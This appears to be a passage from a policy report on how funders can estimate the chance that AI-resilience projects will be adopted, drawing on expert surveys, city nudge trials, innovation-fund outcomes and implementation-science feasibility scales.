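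In the simplest such comparison, the funder multiplies the benefit by the chance of adoption. Suppose all four payroll safeguards together would provide 100 units of benefit and have a 10% chance of adoption, while a version without the rollback protocol would provide 40 units and have a 50% chance. The expected benefits are 10 and 20, so the weaker version is the better choice. However, if nobody can reverse a wrong decision without that protocol, the weaker version might provide only 5 units, and its expected benefit falls to 2.5. The funder has to recalculate the benefit every time the proposer drops something to please a veto player. Proposers are somewhat tempted to skip this step, because the project keeps its name and budget even when it loses its useful part.

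### Testing a body of expert advice

The claim that experts forget about institutions should be tested on advice that experts have given. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports a large canvass on resilience to AI, run by Elon University in the United States between December 2025 and February 2026. The university's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 experts, of whom 386 answered at least one question and 251 answered the open-ended one. They included technologists, academics, analysts and people in government agencies.

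The center did not choose the experts at random, and fewer than one in ten of those it invited replied, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. Experts in general may think differently. This matters less here, because the test concerns what the recommendations contain. However, a gap in them can't show that experts as a profession ignore institutions.

Anderson and Rainie report that the respondents urged an "institutions-first" agenda because individual grit would not be enough. The executive summary groups the recommendations by who should act: governments, AI developers, business leaders, educators, civil society and individuals. It therefore identifies adopters, at least as broad categories, which the project lists in the previous section usually don't.

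The summary gives little detail on how its recommendations would be carried out. Governments should forge treaties, set enforceable "red lines", require independent safety audits before deployment and reform taxes to discourage the replacement of workers. Requiring an audit takes legal authority, but the summary names no law, agency or legislature that would supply it. Educators should teach "existential literacy", the respondents' term for understanding how technology shapes people's goals and identities. The summary doesn't mention who sets the curriculum or which lessons would be cut to make room for it. Civil society should "invest heavily" in places where communities meet, but the summary gives no amount or source of money. Business leaders should create areas of work where AI is prohibited. Managers usually have the authority to do this, since they can decide how their own staff work,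 but the summary doesn't explain why they would accept the cost.

The summary is a poor place to look for such detail, since it condenses some 300 pages and Anderson and Rainie used language models to help identify the broad themes. The individual essays are a fairer test. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* collects 41 of them on institutional leadership. The opening essay, by Antoine Vergne of the participation group Missions Publiques, comes closest to a counter-example. He wants people to ask "Who decides?" and to build that question into institutions. He proposes giving randomly selected citizens binding decision rights over the deployment of AI, and cites citizens' assemblies and participatory budgeting as methods that already work.

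Vergne's proposal therefore names a decision-maker and the kind of power it would have. It doesn't specify which existing body would give up that power, under what law, or who would pay for the assemblies. He proposes that the surplus from AI should go to common funds, cooperatives or a basic income, but this plan distributes wealth and doesn't budget for the new institution. Whoever holds the decision rights now would be the hardest veto player to persuade, and the essay offers no reason for them to agree.

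Other essays in the collection discuss institutions more generally. Stefaan Verhulst of New York University's GovLab argues that the health of digital life depends on who designs the platforms and under what incentives. He describes the problem well but doesn't say who would change the incentives. Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern University calls for education and "enforceable policy" without saying who would enforce it. Fernando Barrio of Queen Mary University of London pays more attention to differences between adopters. He warns that societies with strong institutions and regulators will be able to contest AI systems, while others will experience automation as imposed and hard to refuse. A funder could conclude that a measure that works in one country may not find a capable adopter in the next.

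So the charge of oversimplification is partly right. The summary and these essays contain a good deal about what institutions should do but very little about which official would act, under what law or with what money. But the Imagining the Digital Future Center had asked respondents which capacities, practices and resources would make people resilient and what actions "we" must take now. It did not ask who would have to approve those actions, and people asked about human flourishing rarely bring up budgets. Aqrawi-Whitcomb's commentary is about as long as some of the essays but comes much closer to describing a specific decision, largely because it starts from one payroll system and the contract behind it.

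Broad advice can still help a legislator who has the authority to act and is looking for a cause. A funder has to turn it into a specific project before paying for anything, and doing so can change what is being proposed. The canvass separately recommends that governments require safety audits and that AI developers submit to them. A voluntary audit, such as OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors, needs the consent of one company, which can withdraw it. A compulsory audit needs a law, an agency to enforce it, trained auditors and a budget for all of this, and the companies that stand to lose will lobby against it throughout. A voluntary audit could begin within months, but it would cover only the developers that agree to it.

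## How often tested ideas are adopted, and how well experts predict it

Funders have few records from which to estimate a base rate for adoption. One of the best comes from *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, for which DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) asked 30 US cities what they had done with the results of 73 experiments.

### What the cities did with their own results

Between 2015 and 2019, the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public services, helped city departments improve their letters, postcards, emails and text messages. In a typical trial, a city randomly sent people with unpaid traffic fines either the usual letter or a simplified one, then compared how many in each group paid within three months. Economists call such a small change in wording or presentation a nudge. The average nudge raised the share of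 people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

In March 2021 DellaVigna and colleagues began contacting all 67 departments involved. After a year and about four exchanges per department, they had found out what happened after every trial, including the unsuccessful ones. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it in its communications at any time after the trial. This is more lenient than requiring continued use, because a city that sent the new letter for a year and then stopped still counted as having adopted it.

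Adoption should have been easy here, and few AI resilience projects will have as many advantages. Letters are cheap, and the departments had chosen to take part. Their own staff helped design the new versions, and the cities dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began. The Behavioural Insights Team gave its advice for free and tested only changes that the city could plausibly keep. Afterwards it presented the results to the city's leaders with a short, non-technical report. The evidence came from the city's own residents, so nobody could object that it might not apply locally.

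The cities adopted 20 of the 73 nudges, or 27%. This figure leaves out 27 trials that the Behavioural Insights Team and its partner cities began but abandoned because of logistical or bureaucratic obstacles. If the cities adopted none of those ideas, the rate is about 20% of the trials started. The lower figure is more useful to a funder, who commits money before knowing whether a trial will be completed.

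The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 25% of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive effect that was not statistically significant, and 30% of those with a statistically significant positive effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the lowest third of trials to 38% in the highest, but that difference could also be due to chance. Larger cities adopted more nudges than smaller ones (32% against 22%), as did departments that still employed someone who had worked on the trial compared with those that didn't (33% against 19%).

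By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the message. Cities adopted the tested message in 14 of the 21 trials (67%) that modified an existing letter or email, but in only 6 of the 52 (12%) that created a new message. With so few trials, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 45% to 83% for the first figure and 5% to 23% for the second, but the ranges don't overlap. The gap stayed between 52 and 60 percentage points when DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for the strength of the evidence, the type of nudge and the features of the city.

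Cities missed most of the possible benefit because they adopted so few of the nudges. If they had adopted every nudge with a positive effect, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by 2.70 percentage points on average. The nudges they did adopt improved those outcomes by 0.89 points, about a third as much. Cities gained 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points from trials on existing messages, but only 0.32 of a possible 2.48 from trials on new messages. These estimates assume that a nudge works as well in later years as it did in the trial, which may be too optimistic.

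### What the forecasters expected

Before releasing the results of *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) invited people on an online forecasting platform to spend ten minutes predicting them. They received 118 responses, including 67 from researchers, 19 from people affiliated with nudge units and 14 from government workers. The table compares the average forecasts with what the cities did.

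| Trials | Forecast adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 32% | 27% |
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, not significant | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and significant effect | 47% | 30% |
| Original staff all gone | 18% | 19% |
| Some original staff still there | 44% | 33% |
| Smaller cities | 32% | 22% |
| Larger cities | 33% | 32% |
| New message | 30% | 12% |
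| Existing message | 41% | 67% |

The forecasters were nearly right about how often cities adopt nudges (the difference between 32% and 27% could easily be due to chance), but they were wrong about the causes. They expected significant results to raise adoption by 36 percentage points compared with zero or negative ones, but the actual difference was 5 points. They expected an existing message to add 11 points, and it added 55. Across all the factors in the survey, the forecasters' estimates of importance were negatively correlated with actual importance.

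Experience in government helped somewhat. The government workers predicted a gap of 22 points between new and existing messages, which was twice the average forecast but less than half the true gap. When the survey asked why cities might not adopt a nudge, about a third of all forecasters mentioned inertia or something similar, but they predicted no larger a gap than the other forecasters did.

Funders may not be able to match even the forecasters' success with the overall rate. That forecast was an average of 118 guesses, in which many individual errors cancel out, so a funder who asks three advisers may get a much worse answer. The survey also told the forecasters that 78% of the trials had found some positive effect and 45% a significant one, which gave them sensible figures to adjust downwards. A panel assessing an unfamiliar AI project would not have such figures to start from.

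A funder needs to know which projects will succeed as well as how many, and experts who correctly predict that about a third of a portfolio will succeed may still be poor at picking which ones. A funder who wanted as many adoptions as possible from these 73 trials, and who followed the forecasters' strongest belief, would have backed the 33 trials with significant results and obtained 10 adoptions. Backing the 21 trials on existing messages would have produced 14, at a lower cost.

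### Why the new messages stopped

The cost of sending new messages doesn't seem to explain the gap in adoption between new and existing ones, even though cities have already budgeted for their existing mail. If it did, the gap should be smaller for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, but it wasn't. Among trials that used only paper, cities adopted 64% of the nudges in existing messages and 7% of those in new ones. Among purely digital trials, they adopted 83% and 17%, although only six of those trials involved an existing message.

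Departments that already send many messages might also be better run, with more staff and better systems. DellaVigna and colleagues tested this explanation, which political scientists call state capacity, by comparing trials within the same city, and the gap was still 59 points. Departments in the same city can also differ in capacity, so the researchers looked at how many forms each department had put online and how often it revised them. The departments in the trials were much like those in other cities of similar size. But this is a rough measure of capacity, and departments with existing messages did tend to post more forms, so capacity may still explain some of the gap.

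They favour organisational inertia as the explanation. A city first decides whether to send anything, then what the message should say. Someone already has the job of sending an existing letter next year, so only the wording is open. For a new letter, someone has to find the staff time and take responsibility for it again once the trial ends. If inertia is the obstacle, cities that don't adopt the nudge in a new message should send no message at all, which is what happened in all 46 such cases. With existing messages, the city sent nothing afterwards in only two of 21 cases and went back to the old wording in five.

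Evidence also seems to matter more when a city already sends a message. For existing messages, cities adopted 9 of the 10 nudges with significant benefits but only 5 of the 11 without. For new messages, they adopted 1 of the 23 with significant benefits and 5 of the 29 without. When a trial had tested several nudges and the city adopted one, it chose the most effective version in five cases out of six. The numbers are small, but officials seem to read the results when they already have to decide on the wording. A better trial could therefore help a project that fits an existing routine but do almost nothing for one that doesn't.

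Cities weren't randomly assigned to test new or existing messages, so we can't attribute the whole 55-point gap to routine. A city that has sent a letter for years has also shown that it wants to send it, so some of the gap may reflect what cities already cared about. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that a new message takes more work to set up, so the staff who agreed to one probably had higher hopes for it. This is plausible for the people who ran the trial, but less so for the managers who had to find room for the message afterwards.

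DellaVigna and colleagues also asked 62 city employees to rate seven kinds of help with routinely sending a successful message, on a scale from 1 (not at all helpful) to 5 (extremely helpful). Seventeen of them came from cities that had dropped a nudge despite good results, and the others worked elsewhere in city government. Priority from key decision-makers scored highest, at 4.25. Stronger evidence and simple reminders scored lowest, at about 3.2 each, below money, training, extra staff and technical support. One respondent explained that evaluation was an extra on top of people's regular jobs, so if a manager didn't expect it, "it falls off their priority list". Employees may be more comfortable blaming their leaders than themselves, but their answers fit the pattern of adoption well.

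In a talk at the Center for Global Development's *Scaling Evidence-Based Policy Innovation* (2025), the economist Michael Kremer said that ideas from innovation units inside government, such as nudge units, have a natural path to wider use because the units choose ideas that the government already wants. The city trials suggest that this is true mainly when the government already carries out the activity involved.

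### When evidence does change policy

Evidence does sometimes affect whether ideas are adopted. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were attending a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. The presenter described trials that found such letters work, showed a template and handed out a short brief.

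Hjort and colleagues telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached 81% of them. In the group that received no invitation, 32% of municipalities used tax reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who did not attend, the increase was about four points.

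Several features of the experiment probably made adoption more likely. Brazilian mayors have considerable personal power over local policy, so the session gave the evidence directly to the person who decides. Many mayors already wanted more tax revenue, and the letters were cheap and uncontroversial. The session also told the mayors that the policy existed and gave them a template, so a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. For a funder, the experiment shows that information can help when an official has the authority and motive to act but lacks the knowledge, whereas staff in the US cities already knew the results.

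DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the Brazilian data to see whether existing routines mattered there too. They estimated that the session was far more persuasive in municipalities that already sent a letter and only had to change its wording. But a different model, in which some mayors adopted the letter and the recommended wording together, fits the data at least as well. The Brazilian results are therefore consistent with inertia but add little independent support for it.

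Michelle Rao (2025) studied 128 evaluations of a much bigger policy, conditional cash transfers, which pay poor families on condition that, for example, their children attend school. Governments had collaborated on more than half of the evaluations, so they almost certainly knew the results. According to VoxDev, Rao found no relationship between what an individual evaluation concluded and how much the government later spent on the programme. Budgets depend on many other things, so an evaluation could still have influenced a programme's design. No one seems to have repeated the follow-up of the US cities elsewhere, but Rao's result agrees with its finding that the strength of the evidence matters little.

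### Innovations that reached a million people

Kremer helped found Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within the US foreign aid agency USAID, and later studied its first grants. Between 2010 and 2012 the fund supported 41 innovations, including solar power for homes, water treatment and software for health workers. Nine of them (22%) each reached more than a million people. In his Nobel lecture, Kremer (2019) reported that these nine accounted for over 95% of the 56 million users the portfolio had reached by the end of 2018.

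Innovations that cost less than $3 per person were three times as likely to reach a million users. Innovations distributed through an existing network, such as a government or a large company, instead of being sold directly to consumers were also three times as likely to do so. The two features often went together, because finding each customer separately is too expensive for a product that costs under $3. Kremer and Thomas, in *Which Development Innovations Scale?*, extended the analysis to grants made up to 2014 and again found that low cost and existing distribution predicted success. Their sample includes the earlier grants, so this is only partly a new test.

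Kremer also found that innovations were five times as likely to reach a million people if they already had experimental evidence of impact and cost-effectiveness when they applied. The city study made a different comparison, which may explain why its results seem to contradict this. DellaVigna and colleagues compared good results with bad ones among 73 nudges that had all been tested in trials, while Kremer compared projects that had good evidence with projects that mostly had none. A credible trial may get a proposal considered, after which a somewhat better result adds little. Another possible explanation, which Kremer points out, is that innovators only pay for a trial when they are already confident of success. With 41 innovations and nine successes, the sample is too small to show which explanation is right.

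One of the nine shows how an adopter's existing business can help a new idea spread. Two researchers designed stickers for Kenyan minibuses that encourage passengers to speak up against reckless driving. A trial found that the stickers cut insurance claims by 25%. An insurance company then made them a condition of cover, and they spread to more than 40,000 minibuses. The insurer saved money whenever a bus avoided an accident, and it only had to add a condition to its existing contracts with owners to enforce the stickers.

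The fund was a good investment despite its low rate of success. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, estimated that five of the innovations had produced $281 million in net benefits by 2019, while the entire portfolio cost $16 million. Early pilots were less likely than projects at the testing stage to reach a million people (17% against 25%), but they cost less, so both groups reached about eight people per dollar. Kremer helped to create the fund, and some of the innovations were partly his own. But his conclusion is fairly robust because he counted only the benefits he could value and compared them with all of the costs.

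### Choosing a base rate

DellaVigna and colleagues collected adoption rates from other studies and found that 27% was in the usual range. But that range is very wide, partly because the studies counted different things.

| Setting | What counted as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sites of a US car rental firm | Varying the price by the age of the car | 0% |
| 132 football makers in Pakistan | Making over 1,000 balls with a more efficient method | 14% |
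| 41 innovations funded by USAID | Reaching over a million people | 22% |
| 73 trials in US cities | Using the nudge after the trial | 27% |
| 1,465 Brazilian municipalities | Using tax reminders a year or more later | 36% |
| 17 textile firms in India | Share of management practices in use nine years later | 46% |
| 633 policies tested in Chinese regions | National roll-out | 54% |

The Brazilian figure is misleading as a base rate because about 32% of municipalities used reminders without any help from the experiment. The Chinese rate comes from a central government that could order a roll-out, and local politicians often made an extra effort during the trials. The football makers and the car rental firm stood to make money from the change but still mostly declined it. A funder can get almost any answer by picking a different row, so the choice needs a reason, such as an adopter or a cost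 similar to the project's.

None of the rows closely resembles an AI resilience project. Many of these projects ask an institution to start doing something new that costs money and faces some opposition. The nearest figure in the city data is the 12% for new messages, which seems too high for a project that also needs a budget and a change in the law. DellaVigna and colleagues also expect political and financial barriers to be higher in other settings. But some resilience projects may matter more to an institution than a reminder postcard does to a city. A water utility that has just suffered a cyberattack may give a security tool the priority that the city staff said was missing, and a legal duty can force an institution to create a routine. A forecaster can reasonably start well below 27% for a new and expensive project, then revise the estimate substantially if there is specific evidence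 about the adopter.

The question about existing routines should carry over better than any of the percentages. A funder can ask who at the adopter already does something similar every month and would continue without the grant. In the hypothetical school district, caretakers may already change the filters in the ventilation system. Switching to better filters would only change what they order, while buying a separate air cleaner for each classroom would create a new task. The district would still need a reason to switch, because it would lose money if the better filters cost more than they save. Better filters may also protect people less than separate air cleaners would, so the funder would have to check how much protection they provide. Some projects, such as a new body to collect early signs of bioterrorism, have no existing routine to build on. Their budgets should cover creating one,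 including a permanent post and a manager who expects the work to be done.

Proposals could make such questions easier to answer. *What makes research adoptable at scale?* (Spohn, Linos and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and manual checks to classify nearly 16,000 documents from 27 research organisations and collections of evidence. Only 14% met its standards for credible evidence that a programme works. Information that would help an official decide whether to adopt the programme was also scarce. The paper proposes an adoptability score with nine parts, including cost, legal context, political context and what it takes to run the programme. The score measures only whether this information exists, so a programme with thoroughly documented politics would score well even if those politics made adoption almost impossible. The score is useful as a checklist for authors, but funders can't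 use it as a probability of adoption.

DellaVigna and colleagues also recommend collecting adoption data systematically and recording whether each project builds on something that already exists. Funders of AI resilience could do this with little effort by recording the intended adopter, the routine it would use and the experts' forecast when they make each grant, then asking every adopter a few years later what happened. After a few dozen grants, a funder would have adoption rates from its own field and would know whose predictions to trust. The Institute for Progress's account of its own plans came too early and was too selective to give a base rate.

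## Asking experts and intended users to rate feasibility

Funders without their own adoption records can instead ask experts and intended users to rate how feasible proposals are. A few dozen respondents can rate a hundred proposals within weeks, but the ratings depend on who responds and how the question defines "feasible". The main surveys on AI have mostly asked researchers, and mostly about whether the work is possible or useful. Health researchers have more experience surveying intended users, and their findings suggest treating the ratings with some caution.

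### Surveys, Delphi rounds and interviews

In a one-off survey, each respondent scores each proposal, usually from 1 to 5, and the organiser averages the scores. The average can hide a decisive objection. Suppose 20 people rate a plan for water utilities to share details of cyberattacks, and 19 give it a 4. The other respondent, who buys software for a utility, gives it a 1 because her vendor contract forbids sharing the data. The plan still averages 3.85.

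A Delphi study lets the other panelists learn the buyer's reason. Respondents answer anonymously, which makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague. They then see the group's scores and comments and can revise their answers over two or more rounds. If the buyer explains her contract in the first round, the others can lower their scores in the second. But further rounds will make the group more confident in its mistake, without correcting it, if nobody on the panel has bought software for a utility.

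In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) and more than 100 other contributors from 13 countries set out research priorities that they broadly share. Participants commented on drafts in several rounds, in writing and in person. The resulting list shows where people agree, but without individual scores it gives a funder little idea of who had doubts. For child safety and image-based abuse, the contributors judged the science comparatively mature and held that progress now depends on standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. A funder in that field would probably achieve more by persuading platforms to use existing detection tools than by paying for a new one.

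In a structured interview, the researcher asks each intended user the same questions and can follow up on the answers. This takes much longer per person than a form, but an interviewee can raise an obstacle that nobody thought to include on the form.

### Importance times tractability

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, ranked areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people did so. They rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

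- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for each area:

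promise = importance × tractability

The maximum is 5 × 5 = 25. These five areas scored highest:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
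| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

The exact order means little because each area received only about five assessments on average. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas for having too few. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had chosen 4 instead of 5, it would have fallen to third place. The broader preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable because nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring.

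Respondents couldn't record doubts about adoption under either statement, because the importance statement assumes that someone implements the solutions and the tractability statement concerns progress in research. That wording was reasonable for a survey about what to research, but a funder can't infer from "tractable" that a solution is likely to be used. The respondents were also poorly placed to judge adoption, since only one of them worked mainly for a government.

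Doubts about adoption may have affected the ratings anyway. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who can reach a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Six of the ten areas with the largest gaps between the two scores were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such work needs larger programmes lasting several years. But AI companies would also have to do much of this work on their own systems, so some respondents may have been thinking of the companies' reluctance. A bigger grant would help with the cost of the work but might not overcome that reluctance.

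Multiplying importance by tractability to score projects can mislead, as two invented examples show. The first is a centre to which rival AI companies would report every near-accident. The second is an improved backup drill for hospitals that already hold one each year. Suppose experts rate the centre 5 for importance and 5 for tractability, because the information would be valuable and the software is simple, and rate the drill 3 and 4. The centre scores 25 and the drill 12, but no company has agreed to report anything and no regulator can force companies to, while perhaps one hospital in five would adopt the new drill.

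| Scoring method | Reporting centre | Backup drill |
|---|---|---|
| Importance × tractability | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| With a third rating, from 1 to 5, for adoption | 25 × 1 = 25 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| With a probability of adoption instead | 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 | 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 |

Adding a third rating for adoption, from 1 to 5, still ranks the reporting centre above the drill. A hopeless project can score at most five times lower than a certain one, while its real chance of adoption may be a hundred times lower. Using a probability instead of a rating puts the drill first, because a probability can be close to zero. But the probability is still a guess, and experts who predicted which ideas US cities would adopt were badly wrong about the causes. It is safer to treat adoption as a separate condition than to include it in the multiplication. The funder can then defer the reporting centre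 until someone finds a company willing to report or a regulator able to require reporting.

### What larger surveys of AI risks and safeguards asked

The largest recent panel rated risks from AI, not the feasibility of projects to address them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts assessed 24 risks, estimating how severe the harm would be over five years, how vulnerable various groups and 14 industry sectors were, and who was responsible for dealing with each risk. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations took no new measures. They considered the information, finance and national security sectors the most vulnerable.

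The study therefore measured how dangerous experts think the risks are and who they think is exposed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it did not measure whether any safeguard would work or whether an institution would adopt it. The experts also gave estimates for a world in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. In that scenario, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 22% to 12%. This fall does not measure feasibility, because the scenario assumes that organisations make the effort. Saeri and colleagues also kept the description brief, so each expert may have imagined different measures, and estimates for the most dangerous risks had the most room to fall.

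The responsibility ratings come closer to identifying adopters, because the definition of responsibility included having the skills and resources to address the risk. But it also included the obligation to act and the extent to which an actor causes the harm. Experts gave one score for all three, so a high score shows only that they think somebody ought to act. They rated developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" highest. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines a governance actor as any entity that creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines, which would include both a parliament and a technical committee. The sector ratings are more useful to a funder as a hint about where to start looking for adopters. For example, a bank that loses money to AI-assisted fraud at least has a motive to buy protection.

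In an earlier survey, reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to assess 27 measures that AI developers could take, including outside audits before a model's release, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, and the figure for outside audits was 98%.

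In these figures, "not feasible" meant that scientific or technical understanding was too weak for robust implementation. It was one of the options in a question about effectiveness, so an expert who rated a measure's effectiveness was counted as thinking it feasible. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. These assumptions were a sensible way to isolate the value of the measures themselves, but they exclude nearly everything that could stop their adoption. Only 8% of the respondents came from industry, less than half the share that the researchers had aimed for. The survey provides good evidence that experts see no technical barrier to outside audits, but it doesn't show whether any company would accept them or any legislature would require them.

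*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for this purpose, asking separately whether a policy was desirable and whether it was likely. The researchers ran a two-round "Policy Delphi" in mid-2024 with 29 European experts on AI policy, some of whom worked for the European Commission or Parliament. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements rather than settle them, so the researchers asked new questions and included new people in the second round. Of the respondents, 86% considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% considered it likely. A single rating of how "promising" the policy was could have fallen almost anywhere between those figures.

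Twenty-odd answers per question are too few to give a precise probability. Experts can also call a policy unlikely for many reasons, and a funder needs to know the reason before deciding whether a grant could change it. But if a prediction has a date, someone can check it later.

Asking people to rank options also reveals conflicts that ratings can hide. Several of Ojanen and colleagues' respondents praised citizen participation in written comments, yet the panel ranked it last among the priorities. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 experts, who disagreed when ranking the measures even though their ratings of how well each one works did not split into opposing camps. Technical detection, for instance, averaged 4.57 out of 7, with most answers close to the middle. The survey attributes the disagreement over ranking to different priorities. A respondent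 can give every option a fairly high score, but a school district with money for one project has to choose, so intended users should rank a proposal against things they already want to buy.

### Scales for intended users

Health researchers often ask the nurses, doctors and therapists who would have to change their work whether a new practice is feasible. The best-known short questionnaires come from *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (Weiner, Lewis and colleagues, 2017). They measure three judgements about a new practice, each with four statements that users rate from "completely disagree" (1) to "completely agree" (5). Anyone can use the questionnaires for free and insert the name of their own project.

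| Scale | What the user judges | Sample statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Whether the user likes it | "I welcome [the project]"; "[The project] meets my approval" |
| Appropriateness | Whether it suits the problem and the setting | "[The project] seems fitting"; "[The project] seems like a good match" |
| Feasibility | Whether people could carry it out there | "[The project] seems doable"; "[The project] seems easy to use" |

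The distinction is useful for resilience projects. A hospital's head of security might welcome a new tool and consider it right for the problem, but know that the night shift has nobody to run it. Asking only whether the tool is a good idea would not reveal the staffing problem.

In one test of the scales, Weiner and colleagues asked 326 mental health counsellors to read a story about a therapist who was considering a new practice, then rate how she felt about it. When the researchers varied the story, for example by making the practice easier or harder to carry out, the scores changed as they should. Some of the counsellors rated the same story again several weeks later and gave similar answers. So the scales record opinions fairly reliably. The tests couldn't show whether those opinions predict use of a practice, because the therapist was fictional and never had to decide. Weiner and colleagues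 planned to study that later.

The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, also widely used by health researchers, is a checklist with no overall score. It groups the influences on uptake under five headings: the innovation, conditions outside the organisation, conditions inside it, the people involved and the process of introducing the change. For the hospital's security tool, these would cover how complicated the tool is, what regulators and insurers require, whether the night shift has spare staff, whether the head of security has enough authority to insist on its use, and who would plan the installation. The framework works best as a source of interview topics, because a user who rates the tool 2 out of 5 for "doable" hasn't explained which of these influences is the problem.

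### Do high scores predict use?

The scales had been in use for years by 2024, when Fehlberg, Stark and colleagues noted in *Blurring the lines* that little evidence linked these ratings to actual adoption, and that there was no agreed score above which a project should go ahead. A funder therefore has no basis for a rule such as "fund anything above 4".

*Do Provider Characteristics and Perceptions Influence the Adoption and Implementation* (Diaz, Milner and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more direct tests. It followed 124 mental health workers in California who had trained to deliver a treatment for sleep problems. The workers then filled in Weiner and colleagues' three scales and answered two further questions, one about their confidence and one asking "how willing are you to try out the sleep coaching?" Their answers were very positive, averaging between 4.56 and 4.66 out of 5 on the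 three scales and 4.40 on willingness and confidence combined.

Each worker later referred about three patients on average, of whom about 1.5 completed the treatment. Neither the scales nor the stated willingness predicted how many patients a worker referred, how many sessions each patient received or how many finished. Together the ratings explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in these outcomes.

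This doesn't prove that the ratings are worthless. The workers had volunteered, and the analysis left out anyone who took the training but treated no patients. Scores also can't predict much when almost all of them are close to 5. A low score might still be a useful warning. But a funder who asks friendly volunteers about an appealing project will be in much the same position as Diaz and colleagues, with high scores from almost everyone and no way to tell who would seriously use it and who was being polite.

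The workers' professions were more informative than their opinions. Occupational therapists referred about seven patients each, of whom about five completed treatment, while marriage and family therapists referred about three each, of whom about one completed it. The study included only about six occupational therapists, so these numbers are uncertain. Diaz and colleagues suggest that sleep is already a core part of occupational therapists' training and role. This fits the finding that US cities mostly adopted changes to letters they were already sending.

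Ratings on the acceptability scale tend to be positive and cover a narrow range, according to *An innovative sequential mixed-methods approach to evaluating clinician acceptability*. O'Halloran, Sutton and Lane-Fall (2026), in *Challenges in measuring acceptability, appropriateness, and feasibility*, found the same when they asked staff in a children's intensive care unit about a proposed metronome to pace breaths during resuscitation. The median was 4 on the acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility scales, and about a quarter to a third of respondents gave each statement the top score. Nobody had used the device yet, so they were judging a description. Nearly everyone who abandoned the survey did so at the block of 12 statements, perhaps because staff had seen the same statements in earlier surveys. The unit did later introduce the metronome, so high ratings sometimes correctly signal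 adoption.

Feasibility scores aren't always high. Fehlberg and colleagues asked Australian genetics specialists about offering families extra results from genetic tests, a complicated service that would add to the specialists' work. Average scores were close to the middle of the scale, and individual answers ranged from near the bottom to the very top. Users seem more willing to criticise a proposal when they can picture the work it would create for them. A funder could help them picture it by describing the work in detail, for example "two hours a week for one engineer, indefinitely", before asking for a rating.

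People can also like a project without intending to use it. At the seven clinics in *Readiness as a precursor of early implementation outcomes*, staff rated acceptability 4.63 on average before an intervention but rated their intent to adopt only 2.36. Afterwards, intent rose to 4.28, while acceptability rose only to 4.90. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but acceptability was high throughout and would have given little sign of how much intent would change. If a questionnaire has space for only one question, that question should be about intent.

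### Why people say yes

Respondents can say yes to a hypothetical offer without having to find the money, persuade a manager or give up anything else, and saying no may disappoint the person asking. Economists call the resulting gap between what people say and what they do hypothetical bias. It is likely to be worse when a funder is asking, because the respondent may hope for a grant.

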